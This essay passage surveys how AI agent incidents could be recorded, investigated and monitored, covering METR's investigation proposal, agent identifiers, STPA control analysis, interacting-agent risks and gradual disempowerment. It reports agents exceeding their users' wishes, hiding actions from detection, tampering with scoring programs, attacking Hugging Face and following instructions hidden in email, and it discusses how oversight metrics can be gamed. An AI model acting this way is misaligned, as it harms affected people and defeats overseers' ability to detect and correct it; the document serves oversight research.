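Incident counts also don't reflect severity. In one of the observatory's cases, a personal AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. This counts as one incident, and so would an attack by hundreds of agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) instead rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded what its user wanted and on what it did to avoid detection. An agent that openly breaks out of a test environment scores high on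 the first scale and low on the second. The second scale matters more for monitoring, because incidents that agents hide well are the least likely to enter any database.

### Independent investigations

Even a complete list of incidents would not show what caused them. Suppose an AI assistant sends a customer's private files to a stranger. The leaked files alone would not show whether the model misinterpreted the user's request or followed instructions that an attacker hid in an email, which researchers have shown can happen with Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools to find the cause. Most reporting systems rely on public information, which leaves out sensitive evidence such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history.

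In July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a way to get this evidence. AI companies would systematically log incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask what the agent was trying to do, whether it deceived anyone or worked with other agents, and whether it would have gone further in slightly different circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to the model's training.

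Researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The Decoder's summary also mentions ablation tests, in which a company trains a model without some of its data to see what changes. For example, a company might believe its agents learned to tamper with scoring programs because tampering sometimes earned high scores during training. If a model trained without those examples tampers just as often, the explanation is wrong and a fix based on it will probably fail, which the company could not have learned from better logs or earlier reports.

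Confidentiality is a serious objection. Training data and unreleased models are among a company's most valuable secrets, and transcripts may contain users' private information or details of unpatched security flaws. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model responsible for most of it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the outside researchers from testing the model. Investigators could work on the company's premises and publish only what they need to support their conclusions, as Wijk and colleagues did. Someone outside the company would then have to settle disputes over what to remove. Otherwise, readers could not know whether the company had withheld embarrassing facts along with the secrets.

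Full investigations would also take a lot of time and money. METR expects them to take weeks or months, while the narrower study of the Hugging Face attack took six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 of computing. At that rate, computing for all 44 incidents in METR's May report would cost about $17.6 million, not including ablation tests. Large AI companies could afford this, but there may not be enough qualified investigators. METR suggests quicker initial studies to establish basic facts, so investigators can save the longer work for the worst cases. But an incident that looks minor may have the same cause as a serious one, and the Medicare intrusion looked minor to the affected agency.

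Companies might also disclose less if every disclosure could bring outsiders into their offices for months. OpenAI chose which six incidents to publish in September, and it could have chosen fewer. Unlike an airline after a crash, an AI company can often keep an intrusion secret. Investigators could reduce this problem by choosing cases from the company's full internal log, so that publishing an incident would not make an investigation more likely.

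Companies have become more willing to accept outside scrutiny, at least after bad publicity. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and TechFeed reports that Anthropic has asked METR to investigate its agents' incidents. A law could encourage this by reducing penalties for companies that promptly report the incidents they find. It would also have to set a minimum standard for how thoroughly companies search, because otherwise those that search hardest would face the most investigations.

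## Proposals for watching many interacting AI systems

A company can search all its own records and still miss harm that arises from interactions between its AI agents and other companies' agents, because each company holds only part of the evidence. Proposals to fill this gap range from labels on individual agents to statistics about whole societies, but few have had a real test.

### Identifiers and activity logs

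Alan Chan and colleagues proposed real-time monitoring of AI agents, logs of what they do, and identifiers that show when one is involved in an exchange in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), they suggested giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, which others could use to look up who operates the copy, what certificates it holds and what incidents it has caused. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added shared systems outside the agents, including ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person or company, to report incidents and to undo an agent's actions.

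Suppose the manager of a clinic asks her assistant agent to buy 40 boxes of gloves. The assistant passes the job to another company's price-comparison agent, which places an order with a supplier's sales agent. A week later, 40 cases arrive, each containing 10 boxes.

| Agent | Request received | Request sent on |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's assistant | 40 boxes | 40 boxes |
| Comparison agent | 40 boxes | 40 cases |
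| Supplier's sales agent | 40 cases | 40 cases, to the warehouse |

Without identifiers, these entries are in three companies' logs under unrelated job numbers. The supplier knows only that the order came from a rented cloud server. If the comparison company handles 100 orders a minute and its clock may be up to a minute ahead of or behind the clinic's, about 200 of its entries could match the clinic's request by time.

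With identifiers, every message carries the sender's signed identifier and a number shared by all messages about the purchase, like a trace ID in software. An investigator who searches the three logs for that number finds that the comparison agent changed "boxes" to "cases". The supplier can also look for other orders from the same agent and warn those customers. The comparison company could not change its own log unnoticed, because the companies on either side have recorded the same messages.

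This would let investigators reconstruct what happened much faster, but nobody would notice the mistake any sooner. To catch it sooner, somebody would have to monitor orders as they are placed, for example with a program that flags any order ten times larger than the clinic's last one. With identifiers but no logs, an investigator would know which companies to ask, but not what went wrong.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, includes an "agent card" that describes an agent and what it can do. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released that July, signs its requests so that websites can recognise it. That autumn, Google and Visa each introduced a protocol for purchases made by agents. Google's protocol keeps a signed record of what the user authorised, which in the example would show that the manager never approved 40 cases. None of these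 measures gives an investigator the right to read another company's logs. Chan and colleagues' papers set out designs and do not test whether identifiers make investigations faster.

Privacy is one objection, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, since a number that links one purchase across three companies could also help someone follow everything the manager buys. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests a partial remedy in which trusted intermediaries check sensitive records without disclosing them. An intermediary could report that the comparison agent had changed the units in 30 orders, for example, without revealing who placed them. But everyone would have to trust the intermediary, and the proposal is still only a sketch.

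Identifiers could also strengthen companies that are already powerful, because a shop that can recognise a rival's agents can shut them out. In November 2025 Amazon, which has shopping agents of its own, sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops for its users. Amazon said the agent posed as an ordinary browser and should identify itself. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same access as the user, and accused Amazon of bullying.

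Some operators will not give their agents identifiers, and anyone can download an open model and run it without one. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and online services could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which would work best for agents that need a bank account or rented computers. Such refusals would have made little difference on the abandoned German wiki where agents traded test answers, because nobody there was checking visitors. An agent can also pretend to be a person. To prevent that, websites would have to ask people to prove they are human, which would reduce privacy even for those who never use an agent.

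### Looking for missing feedback in advance

Identifiers help once agents are at work. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for gaps beforehand. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because safety depends on how people and machines control one another.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps of STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. They then look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and finally work out what could cause each one.

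Suppose a water utility lets an AI agent start and stop the pumps that fill a hilltop tank, so that they run when electricity is cheap. The loss to prevent is people falling ill from contaminated water. The hazard is low pressure in the pipes, which can let dirty groundwater in through cracks. The control structure might look like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it gets | Feedback it lacks |
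|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Starts and stops pumps | Tank level and a record of its own commands | Whether each pump obeyed; pressure at the far end of the network |
| Night operator | Pauses the agent and runs pumps by hand | A summary the agent writes every 30 minutes | Tank level directly from the sensor |
| Operations manager | Sets the agent's limits and the operator's authority | Monthly savings on electricity | How often operators overrode the agent; how low the tank fell |
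| Agent's supplier | Updates the model | Faults the utility reports | Overrides that nobody reported as faults |

Analysts would fill in the last column by asking what each controller needs to know to give its commands safely. For instance, an agent's record of its own commands cannot show that a pump is stuck, just as the light at Three Mile Island could not show that a valve was.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. The operator might fail to pause the agent when the tank is running low, pause it when it is correctly filling the tank for a fire crew, pause it too late, or hand control back to it before anyone has found the fault.

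To see how a pause could come too late, suppose the agent wrongly stops the pumps when the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres. The tank loses 10 cubic metres a minute, and pressure becomes unsafe below 400, so the utility has 60 minutes. The agent's next summary may be 30 minutes away. The operator needs 10 minutes to understand it and 15 to get the manager's permission, and the pumps take 10 to restart. That adds up to 65 minutes, so pressure would become unsafe even though the summary was accurate and the staff followed their procedures. If the operator could act without permission, the total would be 50 minutes, and a direct reading of the tank level could save up to 30 more.

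Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found the same kind of weakness when they applied STPA to an AI company whose staff use a coding agent. An order to stop the agent could come too late because the company decides slowly or because the warning is waiting in a queue. They defined loss of control as being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm.

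They also used two related methods. One checks whether a planned control structure is complete. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to AI companies' published safety frameworks, along with other public documents and laws, and found nobody named as responsible for four kinds of action, including reporting incidents and pausing or restricting an AI system. The documents did name someone who could expand an AI system's use, but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders cannot check.

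The other method is to study how ordinary work can weaken safeguards even when nothing has failed. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may look only for what the explanation describes. As the agent writes more of the company's tests, staff increasingly judge its new code by standards the agent set. After the company upgrades the model overnight, its monitoring may still be tuned to the old one.

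These are possibilities, because Carlucci and colleagues studied an imaginary company pieced together from public documents. They used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, which they acknowledge could skew the ones they considered. The method for studying ordinary work also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do so.

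To find out whether safeguards are wearing down, Carlucci and colleagues want companies to disclose figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies would publish the totals and share the details with an auditor in confidence.

STPA does not rank the dangers it finds. Flehmig and colleagues, who studied AI that warns control-room staff about hydrogen leaks, propose multiplying an ordinary risk estimate by a factor between 0 and 2. The factor is below 1 if the AI, its operators and their organisation work well together, and above 1 if they don't. But it depends partly on judgments about things like safety culture, so two teams could easily give the same control room different factors.

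A more basic objection is that STPA assumes somebody can draw the system's control structure. One organisation runs most of the water utility, but nobody runs the glove purchase, in which three companies' agents may be dealing with one another for the first time. Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several agents or no single controller for later work. They also argue that even a failed attempt to draw a control structure can be useful, because designers may learn that the system they are planning is uncontrollable and should not be built. That is a good answer for a company planning a product, but it doesn't help with a network of shopping agents that nobody planned.

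### Models of interacting agents

Researchers can still model what the members of such a network might do together. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) developed scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system. They looked for emergent behaviour, which arises when agents interact and which nobody could predict by studying each agent alone. In the grid scenario, trading agents may copy one another and destabilise prices, or keep prices high without any explicit agreement. In the welfare scenario, the agents' interactions produce a form of social scoring.

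Inspecting single agents would not be enough to catch problems that arise when many of them act alike. Suppose 100,000 homes have batteries, and every battery's agent starts charging when the price of electricity falls below the same level. Each battery draws a harmless 5 kilowatts, but together they add 500 megawatts of demand at once. An inspector who tested any one of the agents would find that it worked perfectly. A grid operator could model the surge beforehand, but only if it knew how many homes used the same setting.

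Scenarios show what could happen but not how likely it is, though for high prices we have evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, some of which had begun using pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose if both seemed to have adopted algorithms, but not if only one had. The researchers could find this because German law makes stations report every price change within minutes. Stations did not have to report using an algorithm, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in how the stations set prices.

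Models of many interacting agents are also hard to check. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy et al., 2026), a review of quantitative research on collective behaviour, warns that many different settings of such a model can reproduce the same known facts. A model that matches past market swings may therefore explain them wrongly. The review recommends testing models on data not used to build them, and testing models of systemic risk against historical disruptions. Economists can do this with bank failures, but large populations of AI agents have hardly any history to test against.

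### Who should assess systemic risk

In the policy paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that regulators should treat AI as part of a complex adaptive system, in which people and companies keep adjusting to one another and to the rules. Laws that sort AI systems into risk categories, such as the EU's, assume that a system's risk stays much the same after the law takes effect. Paz expects companies to redesign their products around the categories, which may move the harm somewhere less visible.

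Suppose a law requires a person to review every loan application that an AI system refuses. A bank could have the system approve risky applicants at an interest rate so high that they turn the loan down. Official refusals would fall, but the same people would still go without loans.

Paz wants regulators to map the people and incentives involved, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as companies adapt. Regulators would need modelling skills and continuing access to data to do this. He also claims that no improvement in risk assessment can solve the problem, which goes too far. In the loan example, a regulator would catch the bank by counting the loans people took out as well as the refusals. Constant revision would also make it harder for companies to know what the law requires and give lobbyists more chances to weaken it.

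An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that deployers, the organisations that put AI to use, should assess the risks of their particular uses rather than systemic risks, working backwards from the harms each use could cause. A hospital can find out whether its sepsis model misses patients on its own wards, but it cannot judge what would happen if hundreds of hospitals depended on the same faulty update.

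The essay does address the wider system, however, by proposing that policymakers start from a harm and map all the technology and organisations that contribute to it, with help from outside experts. Its main example is sexual images that people make or share without the consent of the person shown. Companies that compile training data can remove such images, and AI developers can stop their models from producing them. Payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell them, search engines can stop listing them, and websites can take them down. No single company could take all of these steps, and testing the AI model alone would miss most of them.

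Paz and the Knight essay agree that rating a model in isolation is not enough. The essay has the better case on who should do the work, because deployers required to assess systemic risk would be reporting on things they cannot observe. But a map that starts from a known harm will not reveal an unrecognised one, such as the wrongly refused claims spread across 200 insurers. An authority would have to collect comparable figures from all the insurers to find those.

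### Losing influence without an alarm

Some changes may be even harder to notice because most people seem to benefit from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system rebelling. These institutions now need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and officials, so they have reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI can do the same jobs better and more cheaply, organisations that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't.

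The loss could then spread from one institution to another. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. The companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could eventually become irreversible and might lead to human extinction.

The usual statistics might not show that people are losing influence, because the economy could still grow while crime fell and public services became more efficient. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 300 while the share that goes to workers falls from 60 per cent, roughly the current figure in the United States, to 25 per cent. Workers' total income would rise from 60 to 75, but their share of the economy would fall by more than half, and they would lose much of their power to decide what it produces.

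Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human and AI influence directly. Their economic indicators include AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much popular content people create and how deep people's relationships with AI become. For politics, they would look at AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, how complex laws are, and whether elections and other democratic methods still change what governments do.

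Some of these indicators would be hard to measure. Statisticians already publish labour's share of income, but to calculate AI's share they would have to decide, for example, how much of a bank's profit came from its software. The complexity of laws is a weak sign, since tax codes were hard to read long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and how much loss of influence would be critical. An indicator could therefore worsen for years before people agreed that it showed a serious problem.

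Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, doubted the argument when the paper appeared. He found the outcome implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what they intend, because people could then ask trustworthy systems to warn them and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues believe reliable AI would not be enough, because anyone who took the slower, more human option would still lose out to competitors.

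It is also unclear how much people's influence depends on their work. Most pensioners earn little from work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that citizens have kept the vote partly because states needed them. No past society has been able to do without most people's labour, so there is no historical case to test this against.

### AI tools for seeing what is coming

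Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes AI tools that might help people notice such changes. It calls gradual disempowerment very hard to detect and stop unless people better understand where events are heading. A forecasting tool would turn a vague question into precise ones and estimate the probability of each answer. A scenario tool would simulate a situation hundreds of times, with AI playing the main actors' roles. An investigative tool would use public records to suggest what an organisation is doing and why.

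Forecasts are the easiest of these to test, because developers can compare the predicted probabilities with how often the events occur, as hospitals can with risk scores. Forethought says that current AI forecasts about as well as strong human forecasters, though its probabilities are not consistently reliable. A scenario about 2030 is harder to check in advance, but developers can try the method on past events, using a model trained only on data from before those events. Guesses about an organisation's motives may never be checkable, because the evidence is often private.

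Past events are also least useful for new kinds of problem, and gradual disempowerment would be one. A tool might correctly predict next year's labour share and still be wrong about whether people are losing control.

Forethought also worries that people will trust the tools too much, or use them to scheme against the public. If better forecasts require more computing, the richest organisations will get the best ones. Forethought guesses that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had them, but says this judgment is worth revisiting.

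### When a measure becomes a target

People change their behaviour when they learn how others classify them or what others predict about them. Kertész and colleagues see this as a basic difference between studying people and studying planets. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noted that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Economists now call this Goodhart's law, and it affects every proposal described here.

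If regulators judged a marketplace by the share of its agents that carried identifiers, the marketplace could improve its score by counting unidentified agents as human customers. An AI company that had to publish the time between an alert and a pause could start the clock when someone opened the alert, which would shorten the published time but not the time the agent kept running. Trading firms could adjust their agents to trade calmly in the regulator's simulation without changing how they trade in the market. Paz calls this sort of compliance "performative".

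The indicators of human influence may be the easiest to satisfy without giving people much influence. Suppose a government limits the share of major decisions that a company may leave to AI. A company that makes 1,000 such decisions a year could have AI recommend an answer to each, pay a manager to approve one a minute, and report that people made every decision.

Regulators can make this harder by inspecting original records at random and having someone outside the company do the measuring. An inspector could secretly replace 20 of the 1,000 recommendations with plainly bad ones and, if the manager approved any of them, cancel those before they took effect. If she approved all 20, the AI would in practice be making the company's decisions, even if the company reported otherwise.
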